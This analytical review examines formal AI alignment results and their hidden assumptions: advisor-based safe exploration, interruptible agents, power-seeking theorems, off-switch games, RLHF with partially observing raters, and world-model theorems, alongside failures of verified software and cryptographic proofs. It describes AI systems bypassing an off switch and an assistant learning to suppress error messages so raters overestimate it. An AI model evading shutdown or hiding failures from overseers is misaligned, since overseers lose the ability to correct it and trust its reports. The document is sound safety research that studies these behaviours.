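The agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. If so, the agent goes ahead, because a sane advisor never takes a fatal action. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. In Heaven or Hell, the agent would delegate the first move, because for each action there is a hypothesis under which a sane advisor would never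 take it.

The quantity *H* = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. Kosoy's bound on the average regret per step is proportional to *H*^(−1/4), and the number of delegations grows as *H*^(1/4). Making *H* 16 times as large therefore halves the bound and doubles the number of delegations. The regret bound also grows at least as fast as *N*^1.5, where *N* is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, *H* has to exceed about 28 million before the bound excludes the worst possible result, even if the bound's unspecified constant is only 1. The actual regret may be much lower than the bound.

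A more serious problem is that the advisor must never make a fatal mistake. If a human advisor has a one-in-a-million chance of steering into the ditch, the agent's check treats steering into the ditch as safe because the advisor might do it.

Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, since a real agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice. Their agent compares its current state with earlier ones in which the mentor took the action it is considering. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise it follows an ordinary learning algorithm that sometimes asks for feedback. This works only if advice carries over between similar states, an assumption they call *local generalization*. For example, what a doctor does about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually be right for a 3.1 mm spot. Formally, using advice from a state at distance *x*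 can change the probabilities of what happens next by at most *Lx*, for some constant *L*.

They measure regret against the mentor and let the mentor go its own way from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is the full *T* − 1, so this measure does count fatal errors. When *n* numbers describe a state, both the regret and the number of questions grow at most in proportion to

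*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)),

apart from a logarithmic factor in the regret. With *n* = 1 the exponent is 3/4, and cutting the bound on the average loss tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many steps. With *n* = 10 the exponent is 21/22, and the same improvement takes about 10^22 times as many. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely better than useless growth in step with *T* when *n* is large, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

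The mentor has to answer every question according to a fixed policy from a class the agent knows. The policy doesn't have to be safe, because the agent only has to do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor drives into the ditch, the guarantee allows the agent to do the same. Kosoy's advisor has to meet a stricter condition, but the agent then approaches the best possible performance even if the advisor is mediocre.

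Plaut and colleagues' agent must also measure the distance between states perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. An agent that mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one won't ask for help when it most needs to.

### A stop button that sometimes has to fail

Human operators can also help by stopping an agent before it does damage. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, want to keep an agent from learning to avoid being stopped. In their example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. Half the time the robot goes outside, it rains and a person has to shut it down and carry it in. A robot that treats these interruptions as part of its task has a reason to stay indoors.

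An agent is *safely interruptible* if it ends up acting as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the goal as having the agent learn how its environment works but not the pattern of interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is safely interruptible and that Sarsa, a similar one, is not. Both estimate the value of each action in each state, partly from what the agent can earn afterward. Sarsa bases that part of the estimate on the action the agent takes next, even if an interruption forced it. Q-learning uses the best action available next, so a forced action doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

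The positive results assume a finite, communicating environment in which the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Interruptions that always worked could prevent this exploration, so the button sometimes has to fail. Under one suitable schedule, the agent ignores the button with probability *c*′/√*n* on its *n*th visit to a state. Whenever it isn't obeying an interruption, it explores at random with probability *c*/√*n*. With *m* actions, the chance of trying any given action is therefore at least *cc*′/(*mn*). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the agent tries each action infinitely often. If *c*′ is 1, the agent ignores the button 10% of the time on its hundredth visit to a state and 1% of the time on its ten-thousandth. A smaller *c*′ makes the button more reliable but slows exploration.

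Orseau and Armstrong mention interrupting a robot at the edge of a cliff. If going over the cliff is one of the robot's actions, the theorem's conditions require the robot to go over it infinitely often and get back up each time. Orseau and Armstrong also suggest using interruptions to prevent irreversible consequences, but the theorem assumes a communicating environment, where nothing is irreversible. The guarantee that the agent finds the best policy depends on this assumption, but the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa doesn't, since it comes from how the two algorithms update their estimates.

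They recognize that the usual kind of convergence makes no sense where errors can be permanent, so they prove that an idealized agent is safely interruptible there in the sense of weak asymptotic optimality. The proof covers every deterministic environment that a computer can simulate, including those with traps. But an agent can meet this standard while stuck in a trap. The proof also needs infinitely many uninterrupted stretches of exploration. The argument about jumping the ditch forever also applies to this agent, because the imaginary garden is deterministic whenever the real one is.

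### Which environments do the power-seeking theorems cover?

The learning guarantees mostly exclude irreversible actions, but the power-seeking theorems are most informative when such actions exist. In a communicating environment, a patient agent can undo any move, so no action gives it more long-run power than another. The theorem about average reward may still predict where most agents will settle, but it can't be used to identify any particular action as power-seeking.

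A critic on alignment forums complained that readers could not easily tell which environments the theorems covered. The critic counted about 19 definitions in the paper and listed cases where the theorems generally or possibly don't apply: environments with randomness, environments where the agent can return to or stay in a nonfinal state, and states from which the agent can take a reversible action. Turner and colleagues claim only that their symmetries are sufficient, so an environment without them doesn't contradict the theorems. Turner agreed that the paper should have explained the conditions more clearly.

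In Turner's summary, the theorem for patient agents compares two actions. The long-run outcomes available after one action must resemble some of those available after the other, and the two sets must not overlap. The critic's example of a cycle was a car on a one-way street, which can stay put or move forward but can't go back. Suppose there are five places, with shutdown at the last, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. The car should stay at the first place only if that place is the best of the five, so four times in five it should drive on, even though this gives up an option and lowers its power. Turner replied that the theorem doesn't apply here because the two sets overlap. He added that most optimal policies still avoid ending at the last place.

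Reversible actions cause the same overlap. If an agent can walk from the hall to the kitchen and back, it can still shut down afterward, so shutdown is a possible outcome of both moves. The conclusion can still hold, because a patient agent loses nothing by going to the kitchen first. If it can settle in the hall, in the kitchen or in shutdown, shutting down at once is optimal only one time in three, as with Off, Left and Right.

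Randomness is a more serious problem. The critic pointed out that the Pac-Man result requires the ghosts to move predictably. If they move at random, no plan takes a surviving player to a particular end state with certainty, so none of that player's futures is a relabeled copy of certain death. Turner replied that the theorems should almost hold in environments that almost have the right symmetry, but he only sketched an argument.

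The earlier example with Off, Left and Right supports both of them. Suppose an agent heading for Left or Right ends up in the other with probability *q*. If the rewards are 10, 9 and 0 and *q* is 0.2, heading for the 10 when the other side has 0 is worth only 8 on average. Shutdown is therefore best whenever Off has 9 or 10, which happens in four of the six ways to assign the rewards. For any *q* above zero, some set of rewards makes shutdown best in most assignments, so a theorem about every set of rewards can't hold. But if the rewards are uniform random numbers, shutdown is best with probability (1 + *q*)/3. That is about 34% when *q* is 0.01, and it reaches 50% only when *q* is 1/2 and the agent has no control over which side it reaches.

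## What if the agent or its overseer sees only part of the world?

A mentor or an off switch protects people only if whoever is in charge can tell that something is wrong. In the off-switch game, the human knew everything the robot knew and also what the action was worth. A lawnmower's owner may know less. The mower's sensors might detect wet grass beside the ditch while the owner is indoors, and the owner might know about a broken fence that the sensors miss.

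*Observability* is how much of the environment's state the agent or its overseer can see. An agent that sees only part of the world has to act on a guess about the rest. An overseer who sees only part of it may approve or reward something that merely looks good.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the AI separate, partial views of the situation. Both want the same outcome, the human is perfectly rational, and there is no penalty for asking her. As before, the AI can act at once, wait for her decision or switch itself off.

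In one example, the human wants to delete some files, and the AI has obtained code that might do it. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
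| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. On version 1.0, approving would lose 1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, approving would gain 2 on average, so she approves. The average payoff over both versions is 1.

Now suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits for the human's decision only when the code is modern. Legacy code yields 3 or −1, depending on the version. Modern code yields 5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where the human refuses it. The average payoff is 7/4, the highest the pair can achieve. An AI that has exactly the human's preferences therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the human makes no reasoning errors.

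The original theorem fails here because the human doesn't know what she is approving. If the AI could tell her which code it had, it could always wait, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove two general results of this type:

- If the AI's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, the AI can always wait without losing anything.
- If the human's observations add nothing to what the AI already knows, the AI has no incentive to wait, because it can work out for itself what a rational human would decide.

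Neither result requires anybody to see the whole state. The original game is a special case of the first.

It would be natural to conclude that an AI will defer more if designers give the human more information or the AI less. Garber and colleagues show that both can have the opposite effect. In a variant of the example, there are three versions of the operating system and two types of code, and all six combinations are equally likely:

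| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the pair does best when the AI always waits for her approval and she approves only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the AI does best to run type A code without asking and wait only with type B, which she refuses on version 1.0. This raises the average to 4/3. If the AI still always waited, the average would be only 7/6, because she can't tell the types apart on version 1.0 and would refuse type A code, worth +1, along with type B code, worth −5.

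In the example of a less informed AI, the AI can try to fix a programmer's bugs. For a novice, a repair attempt is worth 2, 3 or 4 when there are few, some or many bugs. For an expert, it is worth −4, −1 or 2. Only the programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert. An AI that can distinguish all three cases asks her unless there are many bugs. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. For an expert, a repair attempt is worth 1 in total across the two merged cases, and the AI gets this value by going ahead. The AI defers less, and the average value falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

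Garber and colleagues also claim that a limited ability to send messages can turn an AI that always waits into one that hardly ever does. Their example doesn't quite prove this, because with their published payoffs, an AI that always waits can do equally well by using its two messages differently. Making two of the losses slightly smaller fixes the example.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) accurately summarizes the work of Garber and colleagues as showing that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. But in these examples, according to the payoffs in the table, the resistance benefits the human. Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about, in which case an AI that bypasses her to maximize it is a concern. They leave open how often aligned agents would have reason to resist shutdown in practice.

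The agent in Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* earns points for waiting, so it waits no matter what either side knows. In the file example, the pair would lose 3/4 on average by waiting if the agent couldn't send messages. Nayebi's version allows messages, so the agent could report the type of code and the pair would lose nothing by waiting.

### Raters who see only the log

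Human overseers also influence AI systems during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to tune chatbots, human raters compare pairs of outputs, an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices, and training maximizes that reward. Earlier theory assumed that the raters saw everything that happened. Under that assumption and a standard model of how people choose, unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the best policy.

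Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, suppose instead that raters see only observations, such as a log file, and form beliefs about what happened. The raters tend to prefer whichever log suggests the higher *return*, the discounted total of the rewards. Standard RLHF then learns how good a policy looks. Write *J* for a policy's true average return and *J*_obs for its apparent one. Let *E*⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate the return, counting cases of underestimation as zero, and *E*⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

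*J*_obs = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with a truly optimal policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the trained policy looks better, and raters overestimate it more.
- *Overjustification*: the trained policy is worse, and raters underestimate it less.

Under the theorem, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of the two failures when compared with an optimal policy that looks worse. The best-looking policy has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J*, so by the equation its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger. That requires a higher *E*⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower *E*⁻, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, which guarantees that standard RLHF learns *J*_obs.

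One of Lang and colleagues' examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, an open failure −4, and a hidden failure −5, because the user can't see what went wrong. Trying openly is then worth 1 on average, trying with errors suppressed is worth 0.5, and not trying is worth 0. When the log shows nothing, a rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so the rater values an empty log at −1. Suppressing errors therefore looks worth (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5 to the rater, and RLHF favors it. It stops looking better than trying openly only if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is at least 80%. Lang and colleagues calculated such a threshold for their own version, and in a small simulation the assistant's behavior changed exactly where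 they predicted.

Too much suspicion from the rater causes overjustification. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a suspicious rater may assume the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to produce long logs that the user would rather not read.

An assistant can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without intending to deceive anyone, or even representing what the rater believes. The theorem describes the policy that looks best to raters, which real training may not find. That policy can be the wrong one even when raters are careful and their beliefs are reasonable given the log.

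### When feedback still reveals the true reward

A better algorithm might allow for the raters' limited view. Lang and colleagues prove that this recovers the true return, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, under three conditions:

- The raters choose as the model assumes, and the number of comparisons is unlimited.
- The designers know what the raters believe about the events behind every possible log.
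- No two reward functions that disagree about the return of some sequence of events give every log the same expected return in the raters' eyes.

When the last condition fails, Lang and colleagues say there is *ambiguity*, as in the software example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose raters think both cases are equally likely and value that log at 6. Their feedback is consistent with a reward of 6 for either kind of success, but also with 0 for success without suppression and 12 for success with it. An algorithm that chooses the second pair of rewards will teach the assistant to suppress error messages, even though its model of the raters is perfect. The example with long logs has no ambiguity, so the feedback is enough there.

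Lang and colleagues tested an adjusted algorithm on four versions of these examples with a simulated rater. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and the adjusted algorithm found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was ambiguous under their theory.

The condition about beliefs is hard to meet outside a simulation. Beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment. But Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, slightly wrong assumptions about the raters' beliefs lead to only a slightly wrong return. The size of the error in the return depends on the environment and on the beliefs.

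### A theorem that survived

Some results still hold when part of the world is hidden. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The paper defines a *world model* as estimates of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and shows how to calculate these estimates from the agent's choices alone. Several safety proposals need a predictive model to check an agent's plans, and Richens and colleagues suggest extracting one from the agent itself.

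They assume that the environment is finite, communicating and *stationary*, which means that its probabilities don't change over time. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy, one that never chooses at random. Goals consist of sequences of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and *n* is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The estimates are then wrong by at most

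√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose that, in the garden where the owner lifts the mower out of the ditch, the short cut ends in the ditch with probability 0.3. The mower's goal is to take the short cut 100 times and end in the ditch either at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and its first move commits it to one of the two. A competent mower bets on "more than *k*" when *k* is small and switches to "at most *k*" near *k* = 30. Someone who tests it with every *k* can therefore infer a probability of about 0.3.

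Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that considers only the next step doesn't need a world model. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents violated the theorem's condition by failing completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The paper leaves open what an agent would have to learn if it couldn't see the full state.

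Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and see only part of the state. If the agent's failure rate δ is below 1/2 for goals of depth 2*n* + 1, the error is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*)*L*/*n*] + 2*L*/(3*n*) + 1/*n*, where *L* = log[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

The limit is 1/2 because an agent that flips a coin on every bet has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. The last row of the table gives each bound for *P* = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 201.

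| | Richens and colleagues | Cifuentes |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | The full state | Any observations, even useless ones |
| How it chooses | Never at random | At random if it likes |
| Failure rate | Below 1 | Below 1/2 |
| Environment | Finite, stationary, communicating | The same |
| Goals | About true states, with no penalty for delay | The same |
| Largest possible error | 0.048 | 0.074 |

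The extension works because the bets don't reward skillful steering. In a finite, communicating environment, an agent that moves at random will eventually take the short cut 100 times. Its chance of winning then depends only on *P* and *k*. A mower with no working sensors can therefore do as well as any other, as long as it uses its first move to bet on the more likely result.

Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive. A mower without sensors could never learn the probability from its own experience, so somebody would have to build it in. The theorem shows that a nearly optimal policy contains the information, not that an agent with poor sensors will acquire it. Such an agent can also achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if delay were penalized, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal. If the goals concerned observations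 instead of true states, it could become impossible to recover the probabilities at all. For example, when every state looks the same, the agent can do perfectly well without knowing any of them.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers the case where success depends on observations. An agent that predicts observations well on average must remember enough to distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions. But that doesn't generally reveal the underlying probabilities, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations.

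Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reach a similar conclusion for an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. Suppose two gardens look identical from the fork in the path, but the shortcut is safe in only one of them. A mower that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive at the fork with some memory that distinguishes them. But remembering which garden it is in doesn't amount to having a model of that garden. To recover even approximate probabilities, Yamin and colleagues have to assume that the agent's memory can also be used to predict its success at further goals, chosen to test what each action leads to next.

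## How often do proofs hold while systems fail in other fields?

Nobody can yet run most of the systems that alignment theorems describe, so it is hard to tell how often a correct proof comes with a wrong model. Software engineers can run their programs, and some also write a *specification* of what a program should do and a proof that it does so. A proof checker then checks every step of the proof.

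Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Each program keeps copies of the same data on several servers. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. Programmers often make mistakes when they implement these rules.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code and documentation, worked out what each system assumed about its surroundings, and tried to violate those assumptions. Their testing tool duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors, all of which can happen on real computers. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

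The team found 16 bugs: eleven in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, two in specifications, and three in the verification tools. Nine of the eleven made servers crash or hang. The team found no mistakes in the protocols, although they searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for them.

### A packet that arrives twice

Chapar is supposed to guarantee that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. Suppose Ann stores the word "draft" under the name *plan* and then replaces it with "final". Ben reads "final" and stores "approved" under the name *status*. Anyone who has read "approved" should not afterward find "draft" under *plan*.

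Chapar's servers send each other updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. If a second copy of Ann's first update arrives late, the server applies it again and "draft" overwrites "final". Another user can then read "approved" followed by "draft". The server checks that it has already applied everything an update depends on, but an old update passes that check.

The algorithm's designers had assumed a reliable network, where the check is sufficient. Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee holds if the network has the properties stated in the proof. That is true, but Chapar was running in an environment the theorem doesn't cover.

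One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet, whose specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once. The server did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, the proof checker still accepted the program. The developers said they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't include that property.

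### What the numbers can support

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues looked at a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users.

The absence of protocol bugs among the 16 is weak evidence by itself that the proofs helped. If each bug had the same 12-in-555 chance of being in a protocol, there would be a 70% chance of finding none, or about 30% if we leave out the 390 bugs in storage and management tools, which are much more elaborate in the unverified systems. The long, targeted search is better evidence. So is Fonseca and colleagues' explanation that a verified component can violate its proven properties only if the code contains an error and a matching error in the specification or the verifier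 hides it.

The 16 out of 16 figure is the share of discovered bugs that were outside the verified protocols in three research prototypes, not the rate at which verified systems fail. One of the 16 was a borderline case. Code generated from Verdi's verified part ran out of memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, which the proof didn't rule out because it didn't cover memory use.

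### Cases from 2026

A similar division appeared when AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, reports that another AI agent ran more than 105 million tests on lean-zip. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the software that runs Lean programs. That software adds 24 bytes to the amount of memory a program requests. If the request is close to the largest number the computer can represent, the sum wraps around to about 23 bytes, and the program writes past the end of that space. The agent also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archives, which nobody had verified.

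The division is less clear in libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. He also wrote that nine years of use had exposed two specification errors in an older library, HACL\*, and more errors in its unverified connecting code. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, but four were in verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof. Kobeissi is in a public dispute with Cryspen, and his paper is a preprint.

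Even the core of a proof checker can be wrong. Fonseca and colleagues had found serious faults only in the tools around the core, but in July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) fixed an error in the kernel, which decides whether a proof is valid. A malicious program could have used the error to get a false theorem accepted, though the developers noted that such a program already had simpler ways to do this.

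Programmers can also start from a verified protocol and write the code by hand. Lim and others at Antithesis, which sells a testing platform, report bugs in every implementation they tested of Raft, a protocol with a machine-checked proof. The paper that introduced Raft assumes that a server finishes one operation before it starts the next. HashiCorp's popular implementation handles some messages in parallel to save time. A server that has just lost its role as leader can therefore label a new command as its successor's, and different servers may then accept different commands at the same position.

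### Secure according to the definition

Attackers look for such gaps in cryptographic systems. A security proof defines what an attacker can do and what counts as success. It then shows that a successful attacker could also solve a problem assumed to be hard, such as factoring large numbers. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) collects cases in which the definition left out something important.

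One example is TLS, which encrypts web traffic. In 2001, Krawczyk proved that TLS's way of combining encryption with an authentication tag was secure. His model omitted the padding that TLS adds to messages before encrypting them. Two years later, other researchers showed that an attacker could alter an encrypted message and measure how long the recipient took to reject it. The delay could reveal whether the padding or the tag was wrong, which could let the attacker work out part of the message. Later researchers called Krawczyk's proof "mathematically correct" but said that his model didn't accurately describe TLS.

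A 2006 revision made the two delays almost equal. In 2011, a new proof assumed that a rejection gives no clue to its cause. It came with a warning that the result might not apply otherwise. In 2013, an attack exploited the small difference that remained between the delays.

The standard security definition for digital signatures, from 1984, requires that nobody can forge a person's signature on a new message. It doesn't prevent someone else from claiming an existing signature as their own, which became a problem with applications such as online lotteries, where players sign their chosen numbers.

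In a scheme by Gennaro, Halevi and Rabin, a public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *t*. A signature *s* is valid if *s*^*h* leaves a remainder of *t* when divided by *n*, where *h* is computed from the message. Suppose *h* is 7 and the lottery winner's signature is 5. Dividing 5^7 = 78,125 by 77 leaves 47, so the signature is valid under the winner's key (77, 47). A cheat can divide the same number by 161, get a remainder of 40, and register the key (161, 40), which makes the winning signature valid under the cheat's key too. This is just as easy with real keys, which are far larger.

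In a third case, the proof described a slightly different protocol from the one in use. Bluetooth devices exchange points on a curve to agree on a secret key, then display a six-digit code so the owner can check that nobody has interfered. In Lindell's 2009 security proof, the code was computed from both coordinates of each point, but real devices used only the first. In 2018, Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker could change the second coordinates without affecting the code, and would then know the key 25% of the time.

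Koblitz and Menezes blame the Bluetooth failure on treating the curve as an abstract group, which has no coordinates. They worry much less about the *random oracle*, an idealization that treats the output of a scrambling function as truly random. After more than two decades of study, the only failures they know of are contrived protocols that violate obvious cryptographic principles.

Cryptographers also publish many wrong proofs. Koblitz and Menezes list ten notable examples, seven of which appeared at two of the field's most prestigious conferences. One of the errors went unnoticed for seven years.

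### Was there a flaw in the HMAC proof?

HMAC is a method for tagging a message so that the recipient can check who sent it. In 2006, Mihir Bellare proved that a close relative of HMAC is secure if one of its components, the compression function, is secure. He assumed that the best attack on this component was to guess the key, and concluded that, with a common hash function, the method would remain secure for about 2^60 messages.

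In 2012, Koblitz and Menezes objected that the proof uses an algorithm with a particular pair of messages built into it, and that pair exists but is infeasible to find. If the proof can use such algorithms, the component must be secure against them too, and some of them do much better than guessing the key. Koblitz and Menezes calculated that the guarantee then covers at most about 2^30 messages. A server that tags a million messages a second would reach that number in 18 minutes, whereas 2^60 messages would take more than 36,000 years.

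Koblitz and Menezes called this a "fundamental flaw" in the proof. *The HMAC brawl* (Bernstein, 2012) collected the reactions. Bellare strongly objected to the word, and Lindell wrote that there was "NO FLAW here whatsoever", because the proof was in the *non-uniform* model, which allows algorithms with such built-in information. Within a month, Koblitz and Menezes had changed "flaw" to "defect from a practice-oriented standpoint".

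Defenders of the non-uniform model argue that it gives stronger theorems, because it rules out more powerful attackers. Koblitz and Menezes reply that it also requires a stronger assumption, and that it is usually unclear how anyone could test that assumption. Bernstein agreed that the assumption behind Bellare's estimate was false, but he blamed the field's standard measure of security, which considers every possible algorithm and ignores the time needed to find it. He added that the obvious fixes would invalidate many existing proofs, including Bellare's.

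Lindell was right that the proof was correct, and Koblitz and Menezes were right that the figure of 2^60 didn't follow from it. Bellare made the mistake in the modeling step, when he used the best known practical attack instead of the best attack that exists. Prover-estimator debate has a similar gap, since its proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but not that training can find it.

Koblitz and Menezes want to keep security proofs, and they cite Katz's remark that rejecting proofs for falling short of the standards of pure mathematics would be "snobbery at its purest". Proofs force authors to be precise, and they rule out whole categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. But Koblitz and Menezes would rather call them arguments, because the word "proof" suggests certainty and discourages outsiders from asking questions.

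### What carries over to alignment

These cases suggest looking for errors at the boundary between the proof and the real system. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the components at that boundary were typically a few hundred lines of code, and a tester could check an assumption by duplicating a packet. In alignment, the boundary includes assumptions about a trained network, such as that it has a prior or pursues a fixed goal, and nobody has an equally direct test for those.

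The specification is also harder to write for alignment. A property such as "every server applies the same commands in the same order" is short and precise, yet IronFleet's developers and the researchers who studied it disagreed about what correctness included. An alignment theorem may need to define harm or what people want.

People find mistakes in deployed systems by using and attacking them, although the mistake in the Bluetooth proof went unnoticed for nine years. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity* (2024) proposes treating each vulnerability as a counterexample that helps improve the method that missed it. Many alignment theorems describe systems that don't exist yet, so they may have no known counterexamples only because nobody has been able to look for any. Errors in their proofs may also go unnoticed, since fewer people depend on those proofs.

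Researchers can still attack some assumptions early. At OpenAI, people playing dishonest debaters exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments before anyone relied on debate to supervise a powerful system. But a more capable AI system might find gaps that people playing its part would miss. If it used one to do something irreversible, its designers could not repair the proof's model and try again the way the designers of TLS did.

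## Could these errors have been predicted?

The designers of TLS learned about the gaps in its security proofs from attacks. When a mistake might be irreversible, researchers need to spot a bad assumption earlier, preferably when they first read the theorem. The disputes described so far allow a rough test of whether researchers could have spotted the bad assumptions that early.

The table lists thirteen disputed assumptions behind ten results. "Warned" means that the authors named the assumption as a limitation. "In the model" means that a reader could find it in the definitions or the theorem. Years refer to the first public versions. Some conference versions came later: the off-switch game in 2017, Carey's reply in 2018, and the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues in 2021. The challengers were not always the first to raise a problem; Irving, for example, had described the one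 with debate before the experiments.

| Result | Disputed assumption | Did the paper state it? | Who challenged it | How they found the problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI (2000) | The agent stands outside its world | In the model | Demski and Garrabrant, 2019 | Counterexample | Partial repair, 2025 |
| AIXI's optimality (2000s) | The prior is a reasonable one | In the model | Leike and Hutter, 2015 | Counterexample | Narrowing |
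| Utility indifference theorem (2015) | The agent can't gain by building successors or arranging button presses | Warned | Soares and colleagues, its own authors, 2015 | Counterexample | Open problem |
| Off-switch game (2016) | The human is rational | Warned | Wängberg and colleagues, 2017; Neth, 2025 | Further proof, counterexample | Narrowing |
| Off-switch game (2016) | The robot's prior is sound | In the model | Carey, 2017 | Counterexample | Continuing dispute |
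| Off-switch game (2016) | The human knows what the action is worth | In the model | Garber and colleagues, 2024 | Counterexample | Narrowing |
| Safety of self-modification (2016) | The agent optimizes perfectly | In the model | Tětek and colleagues, 2020 | Further proof | Narrowing |
| Regret bounds such as Leike's (2016) | The agent can recover from any mistake | In the model | Kosoy, 2019 | Reading | Repair with an advisor, 2019 |
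| Debate (2018) | The debaters have unlimited computing power | Warned | Barnes and Christiano, 2020 | Experiment | Repairs from 2023 |
| Power-seeking theorems (2019) | The agent is optimal | Warned | Ngo, before 2022 | Reading | Repair, 2022 |
| Power-seeking theorems (2019) | A count of reward functions predicts behavior | Warned | Ngo, before 2022; Thorstad, 2024 | Reading, later a counterexample | Continuing dispute |
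| Power-seeking in trained agents (2023) | Training picks at random among compatible goals | Warned | Thorstad, 2026 | Counterexample | Continuing dispute |
| World-model theorem (2025) | The agent sees the full state | Warned | Cifuentes, 2026 | Further proof | The result survived |

In every row, a careful reader could have found the assumption in the paper. In seven rows, the paper also warns about it, but some of these warnings may have been added after the challenges, since Turner added disclaimers to the power-seeking paper after it came out. Only the problem with debate was discovered through an experiment.

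### Hits and false alarms

A checklist of eight questions would have flagged all thirteen assumptions in advance. The questions are whether the result depends on an optimal agent, unlimited computing power, a claim about most reward functions, a boundary between agent and world, a particular prior, a complete list of actions, a recoverable environment, or full observability.

A flag is a hit if the conclusion changed when someone dropped the assumption, and a false alarm if it didn't. The first nine rows are hits. For example, the off-switch robot stops waiting when the human makes enough mistakes, and the guarantee for debate shrinks when the honest debater has limited computing power.

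Two rows are false alarms. Ngo was right that trained agents aren't optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality from the power-seeking theorems and still found that most settings favor staying on, as long as the agent is retargetable. Cifuentes similarly showed that an agent with a limited view must still contain a world model, at least when its goals concern true states. The other two rows are undecided because the two sides still disagree about whether training resembles a random draw.

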